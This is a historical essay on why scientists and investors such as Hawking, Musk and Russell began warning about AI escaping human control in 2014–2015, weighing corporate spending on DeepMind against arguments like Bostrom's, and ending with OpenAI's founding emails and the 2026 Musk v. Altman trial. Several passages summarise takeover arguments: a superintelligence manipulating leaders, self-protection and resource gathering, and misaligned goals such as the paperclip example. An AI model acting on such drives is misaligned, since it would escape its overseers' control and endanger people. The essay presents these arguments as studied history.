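It is less clear that the price was responsible. Bosker first remarks that Legg's prediction would better suit "a ranting survivalist" than an award-winning computer scientist. She then puts the price at about $400 million and writes that the deal also included "an unusual stipulation that adds extra gravity" to his warning. She attributes the extra gravity to the stipulation, Google's agreement to set up the board, rather than to the price. This was reasonable, because companies pay hundreds of millions of dollars for many kinds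 of business, but it would be odd for one to accept a safety board at the request of people it considered cranks. Still, the Huffington Post would probably not have written about such a board if a small company had set it up by itself.

Google's silence left room for wilder speculation. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, published in Forbes in 2014, the ethicists Patrick Lin and Evan Selinger asked whether the company was building a robot army or "something like Skynet", the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They also allowed that the purchase might simply be meant to improve search, and blamed the rumours on an "information-vacuum". They wondered whether the board was a basic precaution or a last desperate attempt to save humanity. But their examples of why AI needed ethical guidance were things it already did, such as flying aircraft, trading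 shares and conducting surveillance.

Lin was more modest when Re/code interviewed him. In the passage reproduced in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, he said an ethics board should merely raise issues that software designers might overlook. An unnamed machine-learning researcher told Re/code that the board smacked of self-aggrandizement, and that people were a long way from needing to worry about the ethics of AI. Braun, who knew Legg's research, wrote that it had nice theoretical properties and very little practical impact, and didn't mention Legg's warnings. People in the field seem to have been less impressed by the board than journalists were.

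Experts who feared losing control of AI had a chance to explain why, but at least one talked mostly about other things. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, went on BBC radio within days of the sale. According to a news report on the Oxford Martin School's website, he welcomed the board and warned about mass unemployment, mass surveillance and drones. He singled out jobs in logistics, administration and insurance underwriting. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, also welcomed the board and spoke of "short term issues". Armstrong may have thought that a breakfast-time audience would take job losses more seriously than extinction. People who heard about the board this way learned that serious academics were worried about AI, but not that any of them thought it might escape control.

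Even MIRI, which had known Legg for years, called the board "rumored" in its next newsletter. It recommended the Forbes article as the best coverage and added that Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took the risks quite seriously. This gave its readers more information about DeepMind's motives than the newspapers had.

The 2011 interview continued to circulate, and some later coverage exaggerated it. A later Business Insider article stated that Legg thought his team's advances "could be what finishes off the human race." As proof, it quoted his remarks about technology's part in extinction and AI as the century's top risk, neither of which mentions his own team. Stories like this surely drew more attention to the issue, but they may have made it less credible to careful readers, who could see that the quotations didn't go as far as the claim.

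### Thirty years of the New York Times

Individual articles can't show how common such worries were. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) tried to measure this using every article the New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million. They kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism. They also marked which hopes and concerns it contained from a list that included loss of control. The researchers dropped paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less and grouped the rest by article and year.

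AI coverage fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The keywords most closely tied to AI in 2010–2015 included "start-ups" and "doomsday".

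The share of the newspaper's articles that mention losing control of AI grew by more than the tripling suggests. That share is $a \times c$, where $a$ is the share of all articles that discuss AI and $c$ is the share of those that mention loss of control. As a hypothetical example, if $a$ doubles while $c$ triples, $a \times c$ grows sixfold.

But the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a dozen articles about one famous person's remarks could noticeably raise a year's figure. The coding was also lenient, because one worker's tick was enough to count a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one tick in five was wrong. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but lost 41% of the correct cases. Such mistakes would distort the trend only if they became more or less frequent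 over time, and any bias workers had in 2016 from recently hearing a lot about killer robots would have affected how they read old and new paragraphs alike.

The rise in coverage began in late 2009, three years before the ImageNet paper and the auction, so the talent race can't have started it, though it may have added to it. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they point to the revival of neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting that AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures held at Asilomar in California. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, co-chaired the panel, so he may be inclined to give the meeting weight. But in 2009, more than four years before Google bought DeepMind, the New York Times did report that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control.

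The study gives only one figure per year, which is too coarse for the years that matter most. The DeepMind sale in January, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer, Musk's remarks in October and Hawking's BBC interview in December all fall in 2014, so the sale could explain a jump that year as well as the book could. Monthly counts would be more useful, as long as they separated articles about losing control of AI from articles about new Google products.

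A later study of British media helps to explain why optimism was so common. In Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, and journalists cited more people from industry than from any other group. The articles often repeated companies' own claims about AI's value. The study came four years after the DeepMind sale, so the percentage can't be applied to 2014, but the articles on LeCun and DeepMind fit the pattern well. If the pattern held in 2014, an executive who read several enthusiastic articles about deep learning was mostly reading the views of the same few companies.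 It would also explain why the business pages covered AI risk when they did, since reporters who relied on corporate announcements for stories would write about AI's dangers when an announcement included an ethics board.

None of these counts measures belief. To look beyond the press, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their New York Times paragraphs to recognise the fear of losing control, then ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence on Reddit, the discussion site. The program was right about 80% of the time on a sample of 100 posts, and the trend matched the newspaper's. This suggests that ordinary people were also talking about the danger more. But Reddit users share and discuss news articles, so some of the match would be expected even if they were only reacting to the press. The few people whose opinions moved money and policy, such as donors and finance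 chiefs, may also have thought quite differently from both the press and Reddit users.

Concern among prominent people may also have led to press coverage of AI risk. A 2015 article that Fast and Horvitz quote to illustrate the growing concern sets out the problems that "lead people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry." The reporter was writing about AI risk because Musk and Hawking had already spoken about it. Some of the rise in coverage therefore resulted from elite concern and can't explain how that concern began.

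## What the people who warned gave as their reasons

By late 2014, reporters were writing about AI risk because Musk and Hawking had warned about it. In most of the prominent warnings between April 2014 and July 2015, the speaker gave a reason: corporate spending, a technical result, an argument, or something learned from a laboratory.

Such a warning combines the claims that powerful AI would be dangerous and that it might arrive soon enough to matter, and the reasons for each can differ. A company's spending could support the claim about timing, but it can hardly support the claim about danger, because it is no evidence that the company's products will escape control.

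### The Hawking article

On the April weekend when the film *Transcendence* opened, the Huffington Post published an article by Hawking, Stuart Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent ran a slightly different version in early May, titled *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. It called self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri "merely symptoms of an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments". The same phrase appears in a repost of the April version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014).

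The strongest evidence for the spending explanation in any of the public warnings came three months after the DeepMind sale, when four well-known scientists named investment as a reason to expect rapid progress. In the same sentence, they also credited an "increasingly mature theoretical foundation". They did not mention DeepMind, any price or any researcher who had changed employers. One of their examples of progress, the *Jeopardy!* win by IBM's computer, dates from 2011, before the talent race began.

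The four scientists begin their case for danger with physics, arguing that no law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They then cite I. J. Good's point that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. This argument doesn't depend on the money companies were spending on AI. The scientists conclude that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compare humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they'll leave the lights on.

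At least one reader repeated the argument but left out the discussion of money. In *We should take Skynet seriously*, the technology blogger Eugene Wei copied out a long extract, starting where the authors turn to the laws of physics and continuing to the end.

Hawking and his co-authors also reasoned that more investment should mean faster research. A person can think this without believing that Google knows anything special about the future, whereas the outsiders in the spending explanation take a high price as a sign that it does.

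A simple model shows how much difference it could make. Let $D$ be the research still needed for transformative AI, measured in years of work at today's rate, and let research effort grow continuously at a rate $g$ per year. The work is finished after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + gD)}{g}$$

years. If $D$ is 100 and effort doesn't grow, the wait is 100 years. With 10% growth it falls to 24 years, and with 20% growth to about 15. These are invented numbers, and nobody in 2014 had a good estimate of $D$. But they explain why an investment boom might reasonably alarm someone who learned nothing from it about what companies believed.

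The weak step in the argument is from more spending to faster research. When experts are scarce, much of the extra money raises their pay. When Google bought Hinton's company, it hired three people who were already working on neural networks, though it gave them far more computing power. Microsoft's growth from four deep-learning specialists to 70 was probably a better sign of faster research than the price Google paid for DeepMind.

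### Musk's remarks in 2014

Musk's interest in the danger dates from 2012, before newspapers had reported the price of any deep-learning deal. Emerj, a firm that publishes on AI in business, starts its catalogue of his statements with a conversation on 12 April 2014. In it, the investor Steve Jurvetson mentioned that a SpaceX data centre was named "Cyberdyne Systems", after the company that builds Skynet in the *Terminator* films. The conversation was playful, and it is hard to find a reason for concern in it.

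On 17 June he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and in the AI start-up Vicarious to "keep an eye on what's going on", not to make a profit. He said there were "scary outcomes" and mentioned *Terminator*, but when the hosts asked what anyone could do about it, he said he didn't know. Fortune (2017) wrote that worry about AI had driven him to invest in DeepMind. If that is right, the worry came before the contact, and what he saw as an investor could have strengthened it but not started it. His concern would also have led to his spending, which is the reverse of the spending explanation.

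In August Musk gave a different reason, recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced both tweets. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, reported that the warning came after Musk read Bostrom's book. He had also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

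The book's influence shows in Musk's next interview, at a Vanity Fair event on 6 October. He worried about a superintelligence "engaged in recursive self-improvement", and imagined one assigned to get rid of spam email that concluded the best way was to get rid of humans. Bostrom had been making the same point since 2003 with the example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Musk also said that machine intelligence was advancing faster than almost anyone realised, "even within Silicon Valley", which suggests he thought he had seen more than others had.

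Musk's most famous remark came at an MIT symposium on 24 October, when an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk replied that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", as CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who trusts his pentagram and holy water to control the demon, and he asked for national or international oversight. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) noted that he spoke with unusual force, but he did not give reasons for his beliefs.

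About three weeks later, Musk explained his reasons in a comment on the website Edge that disappeared minutes after he posted it. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* preserved the text. He wrote that progress was close to exponential and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast it was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. Business Insider's headline misreported this as a prediction of killer robots within five years.

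Musk's statement relies on private knowledge more openly than any other from the period. DeepMind had published its Atari paper eleven months earlier, so he was claiming either to have seen more than the paper contained or to understand better what it meant. Readers could not check either claim. His shares in DeepMind had gone to Google in January, so by November he was relying on old knowledge or on friends. The deletion may mean that he thought better of the claim, or only that he had written more frankly than he intended.

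### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Edge discussion that Musk briefly joined began with Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier, a computer scientist, was one of several people in the field who dismissed the fear. He was responding to news reports about Musk and Hawking, and Edge's editor, John Brockman, added that Bostrom's book was informing the conversation.

Russell replied there with an essay, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), named after a famous mistake. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that an expert's confident denial is a poor reason to ignore a danger. He wrote that nobody needed a proof that AI would end the world, only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility",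 as quoted in CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). He found the better arguments in the work of Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued that a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help it reach that goal.

Two months later Russell drafted the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference. The guests included Musk and staff from DeepMind and Vicarious. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark drew on the guests' suggestions in a longer paper on research priorities.

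The Future of Life Institute's letter begins with technical successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, translation, walking robots and question answering. According to the letter, once such abilities become economically valuable, "a virtuous cycle takes hold" in which even small improvements are worth large sums, and this draws more money into research. Here too, money is a cause of progress, but it is also an effect, because investment rises only after the technology has started to work. In January 2015, a contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* similarly argued that investment should rise soon, because the consulting firm McKinsey had forecast more than $50 trillion of economic value by 2025.

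Russell contributed to both the article and the letter, so they are not independent evidence that spending was a reason for concern. His undated lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, have a page headed "An industry arms race", where he writes that small improvements become worth billions once a technology is good enough to use. The slides also include the comparison to approaching aliens, this time as an email to which humanity sends an out-of-office reply, and the line that success would be the biggest event in human history. All this material appears wherever Russell was an author, so he probably brought the arms race to the Hawking article. If so, the argument came from one computer scientist who had thought about how investment affects his field, and three physicists were willing to sign it.

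In his slides, he also treated spending as a reason to hurry. He wrote that society should work on control early because "commercial and military momentum will only increase". On this argument, an industry with billions at stake becomes harder to redirect each year.

When the priorities paper turns to machines that might surpass people, investment drops out. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argue instead from insurance. Few researchers would say with great confidence that success in the foreseeable future has a negligible probability, and people insure a house without expecting it to burn down. In symbols, research on safety is worth its cost $c$ if

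$$p \times r \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe without the research, $r$ the share of the danger that the research removes, and $L$ the loss. Take Musk's $10 million as the cost, put the loss at only $10 trillion, and suppose that the research removes a thousandth of the danger. It is then worth paying for if $p$ is above 0.1%.

By this reasoning, corporate spending hardly matters. Someone who raises their estimate from 10% to 14% on hearing what Google paid for DeepMind was already a hundred times above the threshold. The uncertain quantity is $r$, because in 2015 nobody knew whether early research would reduce the danger at all, and the purchase price is not evidence about whether it would.

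The list of first signatories is another reason to doubt that prices had persuaded the signers. It includes DeepMind's three founders, the investors Tallinn and Nosek, and Hinton and Sutskever, whose company Google had bought. These people had received the money or negotiated for it, so they did not need a newspaper report to understand what it meant.

Nate Soares, in MIRI's July 2015 account, gives another reason for Musk's donation. He says Musk was impressed by how quickly AI researchers were turning to the problem. A donor may well want to see that competent people will do the work before paying for it. This would make the conference a cause of the gift, although Musk had been worried for years before he attended it.

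### Russell and Soares look back in 2015

In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview Quanta Magazine published in April 2015, Russell described how DeepMind's program had learned to beat people at Atari games within hours. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said. He was reacting to a newer version of the program, described in a recent *Nature* paper. Google had owned DeepMind for a year by then, so Google's money may have helped produce the result.

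Russell said the program failed at games that require thinking many steps ahead, because it could not form a plan such as "unlock the door" and could only choose one joystick move after another. He estimated that a trip to a conference takes about 1.3 billion physical actions, which people manage by thinking in large steps like booking a flight. He counted "two or three problems like that" and said that if researchers solved them all, he saw no clear major obstacle left before human-level AI.

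This is an expert's reason for thinking that AI might come sooner than expected. His reason for thinking it dangerous was older and unrelated to Atari. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" By 2015 he thought the most convincing argument was about value alignment. A highly capable machine will pursue the goal it is given even if that goal is slightly wrong, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. His slides explain that leaving even a few human values out of the goal can do great harm, because the machine's best strategy often pushes the neglected things to extremes. For example, a household robot might cook the cat if its goal accounts for the children's hunger but not for what a pet means to the family.

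*Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), another interview with Russell, appeared in the journal *Science* that July. According to its introduction, better computers and breakthroughs in machine learning had "brought a flood of research funding" and fresh concerns. On that account, which may be right, the technology caused both the spending and the worry.

Soares wrote that long-term questions about AI were not part of mainstream discussion when *Superintelligence* appeared. He attributed the change to the book, the Puerto Rico conference, and early summits and blogs, and did not mention corporate deals. But he published this the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser and thanked its long-standing donors for what they had made possible, so he had a reason not to credit Google's spending.

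### The tally

The table lists eleven statements according to the main reason given in each. It leaves out brief remarks, such as Hawking's to the BBC, Wozniak's, and Gates's statement that he agreed with Musk.

| Date | Statement | Main reason | Other reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, article | Argument | Spending, recent products |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk on CNBC | Private contact | Films |
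| 3 August 2014 | Musk on Twitter | Argument (Bostrom's book) | |
| 6 October 2014 | Musk at Vanity Fair's event | Argument | Speed of progress, perhaps from private contact |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk at MIT | None | |
| November 2014 | Musk's deleted comment on Edge | Private contact | |
| November 2014 | Russell's essay on Edge | Argument | Past experts' mistakes |
| January 2015 | Open letter | Technical results | Spending |
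| 29 March 2015 | Musk at the Boao Forum in China | Argument | |
| April 2015 | Russell in Quanta Magazine | Argument | The Atari result |
| July 2015 | Soares for MIRI | Argument (Bostrom's book) | The Puerto Rico conference |

The main reason is an argument in seven of the eleven, private contact in two, and technical results in one. Spending is never the main reason, but it is a supporting reason in two.

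Several of these classifications are debatable. The CNBC interview counts as private contact because Musk described watching the field as an investor, but he did not say that anything he saw there had frightened him. In the deleted comment, he described technical progress that he had learned about through private contact, so a stricter reader could count it as a technical result. At the Boao Forum, where he spoke with Gates and Baidu's chief executive Robin Li, he offered more of an analogy than an argument, comparing AI to nuclear research, in which "releasing energy is easy" but containing it safely is very difficult. Soares was explaining why other people had changed their minds, so he was reporting the mood of 2015 more than showing it himself.

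The larger weakness is that so few people made the statements on the list. Musk made six, and Russell wrote, co-wrote or gave four. Both were concerned before the first reported price in January 2014, so neither case can show whether a price could convert a sceptic. The spending explanation is mainly about a kind of outsider who does not appear in the table, since the one investor listed had inside knowledge of DeepMind.

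### Whether Hawking or Musk had more effect

Hawking's article mentions investment in AI, but Musk never cited it. The case that spending raised concern about AI risk is therefore weaker if Musk's remarks changed more minds than Hawking's article did. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI later argued that Musk had broken the silence about AI, which Hawking had failed to do. In his view, Hawking's careful tone signalled that the subject was embarrassing, while Musk spoke bluntly, as if he had noticed an apocalypse across the street.

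In *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a discussion on LessWrong, someone who was working at MIRI in 2014 agreed with Yudkowsky that the Hawking article had a negligible impact and Musk's remarks a huge one, but thought he might be wrong about why. Another participant objected that the comparison was unfair to Bostrom. Hawking wrote before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, whereas Musk's August tweet recommended it, so the real cause might have been a sober academic book from Oxford. The person from MIRI agreed that the book was extremely important.

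Coverage from the time doesn't entirely match these memories. The Daily Dot wrote in October 2014 that Hawking's essay had "made waves this spring" and started arguments about robots enslaving people. The news reports that provoked Lanier included a CNBC piece from June that named Musk and Hawking together. MIRI's staff may have been judging by who contacted them or gave them money, and an article could get wide attention without affecting either.

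According to Emerj, Musk's CNBC interview got little attention, as did his August tweets at first, and the first "press-bomb" was his MIT appearance. So of all his statements that year, the one he gave no reason for got by far the most attention. The people who heard about it were not weighing his evidence, and his fame probably mattered more to them.

Part of Yudkowsky's explanation supports the idea that the talent race contributed to the concern. He thought journalists had expected Musk's remark to be a gaffe, then found that people wouldn't treat it as one, partly because of Musk's reputation and partly because of recent news stories about AI. Many of those stories were about companies buying researchers. If he is right, the deals helped people take Musk seriously even though Musk never mentioned them, but news about what the programs could do would have helped too.

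### What a stated reason can leave out

People don't always know why they changed their minds. Someone who read in January about the price Google paid for DeepMind, and then read Bostrom's book in September, would naturally credit the book because it contained the arguments, and might have forgotten the news story that made the book seem worth reading. Even someone who remembered the story might not mention it, because the price of a company is a weak argument to give other scientists when better ones are available.

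No one in the table named spending as their main reason, but this is weaker evidence against its influence than it looks, because few of the speakers were independent. If spending had moved half of the speakers, and 30% of those it moved would have named it as their main reason, each speaker would have had a 15% chance of naming it. The chance that none of eleven independent speakers would name it is then 17%, which would count fairly strongly against the idea that spending influenced them. But the table has closer to three independent speakers, Musk, Russell and Soares, and the chance that none of three would name it is 61%.

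Spending may also have affected when people spoke. Musk had been worried since 2012, but the earliest public remark from him that Emerj could find came in April 2014, less than three months after Google bought DeepMind. That timing fits the idea that the deals made the subject respectable, but it fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that he had just lost DeepMind to a company he distrusted and no longer had a private way to influence it. If so, he was reacting to the sale and hardly at all to the price. Spending explains Russell's timing less well, because he had raised the question in print twenty years earlier.

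Money may have influenced how AI researchers saw their own field, though they seldom mentioned it. 33rd Square's *The Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a blog post about one of Russell's lectures, called it inevitable that AI researchers would begin to take their field seriously as it brought "huge increases in research investment". Researchers in a field that attracts billions have to answer questions about its consequences that nobody asks about a small academic speciality. This may plausibly explain why so many researchers signed the letter, but it is one blogger's expectation, and no signatory in the table gave it as a reason.

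Half a year after Bostrom's book came out, another contributor to Edge's January 2015 collection complained that many senior intellectuals were still unaware of the recent work on superintelligence and kept talking about science fiction. Donors paid more attention to the book. GiveWell followed it and the replies to it even while its own investigation of AI risk was paused. It was interested in the subject because the stakes were high and few philanthropists were paying attention, and a donor could accept both reasons without any view on what Google had paid for DeepMind.

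## OpenAI's founding in letters and sworn testimony

Musk may have left some of his reasons out of his public warnings. The emails he exchanged with OpenAI's other founders in 2015 are less guarded, and many became public only because he later sued the company.

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. He accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission he had helped fund. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict. The jurors did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle what the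 founders intended in 2015.

The emails are better evidence of that than the testimony. The witnesses were recalling events from a decade earlier, with billions of dollars at stake, and each side attacked the other's honesty. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

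The emails have a different weakness because the parties to the lawsuit selected them. Lawyers wanted messages about money, promises and control, so any emails the founders wrote about DeepMind's price or its Atari program may not have been released. OpenAI (2024) published some of the messages itself, in an article arguing its side of the case.

### Altman's proposal

On the evening of 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the "top ~50" people. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful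 start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, reproduces the exchange.

Altman assumed, without giving a reason, that powerful AI was coming. His figure of 50 matches Bengio's January 2014 estimate of the number of deep-learning experts, perhaps by coincidence. He evidently thought the field was small enough for one new organisation to hire a large share of its top researchers.

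Altman was also trying to win over Musk, who was rich and had lost a bid for DeepMind to Google sixteen months earlier. He may have named Google partly to persuade Musk, so the email is better evidence of what he expected Musk to care about than of his own worries.

In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future "that seems the safest". It would start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it in doubtful cases. For the five, Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

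In October Altman proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In November he planned a bylaw requiring the directors' approval to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The founders were discussing safety in private before they had anything to release, so it is less likely that they adopted the subject only for publicity.

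Musk and Altman's belief in the danger of AI may have come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A LessWrong user writes in a comment under *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* that both men had read it and had met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The book does not appear in the released emails from that year, but Musk had recommended it publicly in 2014.

### Too many researchers in one company

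In November 2015 Musk suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind". He wanted a name that conveyed digital intelligence open to everybody, which he contrasted with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In December he drafted an opening for the public announcement, which said that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated".

Musk told the jury in 2026 that Google had dominated AI in funding, computing power and researchers when he and Altman made their plans, with "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He had raised the same concern more than five years before he sued. In November 2018, he wrote to Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the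 jury that Musk had really cared about winning the AI race with Google. Both sides agreed that Musk had Google in mind, but they disagreed about whether he was frightened or merely competitive.

The talent race could therefore matter for a reason largely unrelated to what outsiders infer from a price. Someone who already expects powerful AI will care who controls it, and if only a few dozen people can build it, that depends on where they work. On this view, Google's purchase of DeepMind was part of the danger because it put more of those people under one owner. Musk would have had the same reason to worry if Google had paid $40 million instead of $650 million.

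This kind of worry can explain why people who already believed in transformative AI went from giving warnings to founding a laboratory, but not how a sceptic came to believe in it. In the email about "Freemind", Musk wrote that if he really thought AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He offered to give the project time that would otherwise go to SpaceX and Tesla.

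The founders feared the wrong people controlling AI more than they feared people losing control of it. The two fears can lead to opposite policies, because a company that keeps perfect control of its AI removes the second danger but may make the first one worse. In September 2017 the same argument divided the founders. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most things. They shared his concern that Demis Hassabis could create one, and for the same reason they objected to a structure under which Musk himself could become a dictator.

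Altman gave the jury a similar account. He testified that Musk had first asked for 90% of the shares in a planned for-profit company, and that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with giving Musk majority control (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, but the 2017 emails confirm that Musk's demand for control alarmed his colleagues.

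### What Musk inferred from Google's resources

In February 2016 Musk came close to the inference that the spending explanation requires. He wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two to three years but would probably pass 10%, which didn't sound crazy to him "given their resources".

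Sutskever, who knew far more about the research, was less impressed. He replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. The unsolved problems he listed included getting programs to learn without labelled examples, apply what they learned in one task to another, and keep learning throughout their existence. Programs were also "doing pretty badly with language", he wrote. Musk's focus on what DeepMind had, rather than on what it didn't yet know how to do, is what one would expect if people who can't judge research rely on resources instead.

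Two things weaken the example. Musk had worried about AI since 2012, so DeepMind's resources did not start his concern, though they may have made him think less time was left. He was also writing a few weeks after DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player at Go. Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress" and should be, "given the talent level over there". He thus saw talent as a cause of progress, much as Hawking and his co-authors had treated investment in 2014.

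Sutskever agreed about the talent, writing in the same reply that "Powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that large computer clusters helped but mattered less. By July 2017 he put more emphasis on hardware. He told Musk and Brockman that it limited what researchers could discover, because breakthroughs had always come from models that took no more than about ten days to train. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. By this reasoning, hiring the best researchers would not have been enough to keep up with Google. The fear that one company could win by employing most of the experts dates from the years before anyone knew how to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors at once.

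### Page's remark and Sutskever's move

Larry Page's opinions connected the fear of a dominant company with the fear of losing control of AI. Musk testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). If Page meant it, the man in charge of the company with the most AI researchers did not regard human extinction as a failure. That is a reason to fear a concentration of talent at Google, but much less so at a company with a more cautious owner.

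Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" but the written record doesn't support so simple an explanation. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, dates the conversation to 2015 but gives no month, so it may have come after Altman's proposal in May. None of the released emails from that year mentions Page's remark. Musk also testified that he had come up with the idea for OpenAI, but Altman made the earliest written proposal, and Musk's reply was lukewarm. Lopatto (2026), in *Elon Musk appeared more petty than prepared*, reported Musk's testimony that he had worried about AI since childhood, so his fear didn't begin with Page's remark.

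By Musk's account, the only one the jury heard, his friendship with Page ended when he recruited Sutskever, who had worked at Google since it bought Hinton's company in 2013. Musk testified that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay, and that Page then "refused to speak to me ever again".

Brockman testified that he had done the hard part of the recruiting himself. According to Local News Matters, he said that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", before finally agreeing by text message as the announcement deadline approached.

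The emails from 11 December 2015 fit Brockman's version better. That morning Musk asked Altman whether "Ilya" had given a solid yes. Altman replied at 12:15 that Sutskever had just given his word, and said the news would go out at 1:30. Musk would hardly have needed to ask if he had been handling the final talks himself. But he offered to phone anyone who was uncertain and called the matter his absolute top priority, so he may well have helped to persuade Sutskever earlier.

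Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Brockman's emails don't give that figure, but in February 2016 he worried about what would happen if Google offered another researcher "the numbers they threw at Ilya". Google had therefore made Sutskever an unusually large offer, though the exact figure comes from his memory.

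### Bidding against Google

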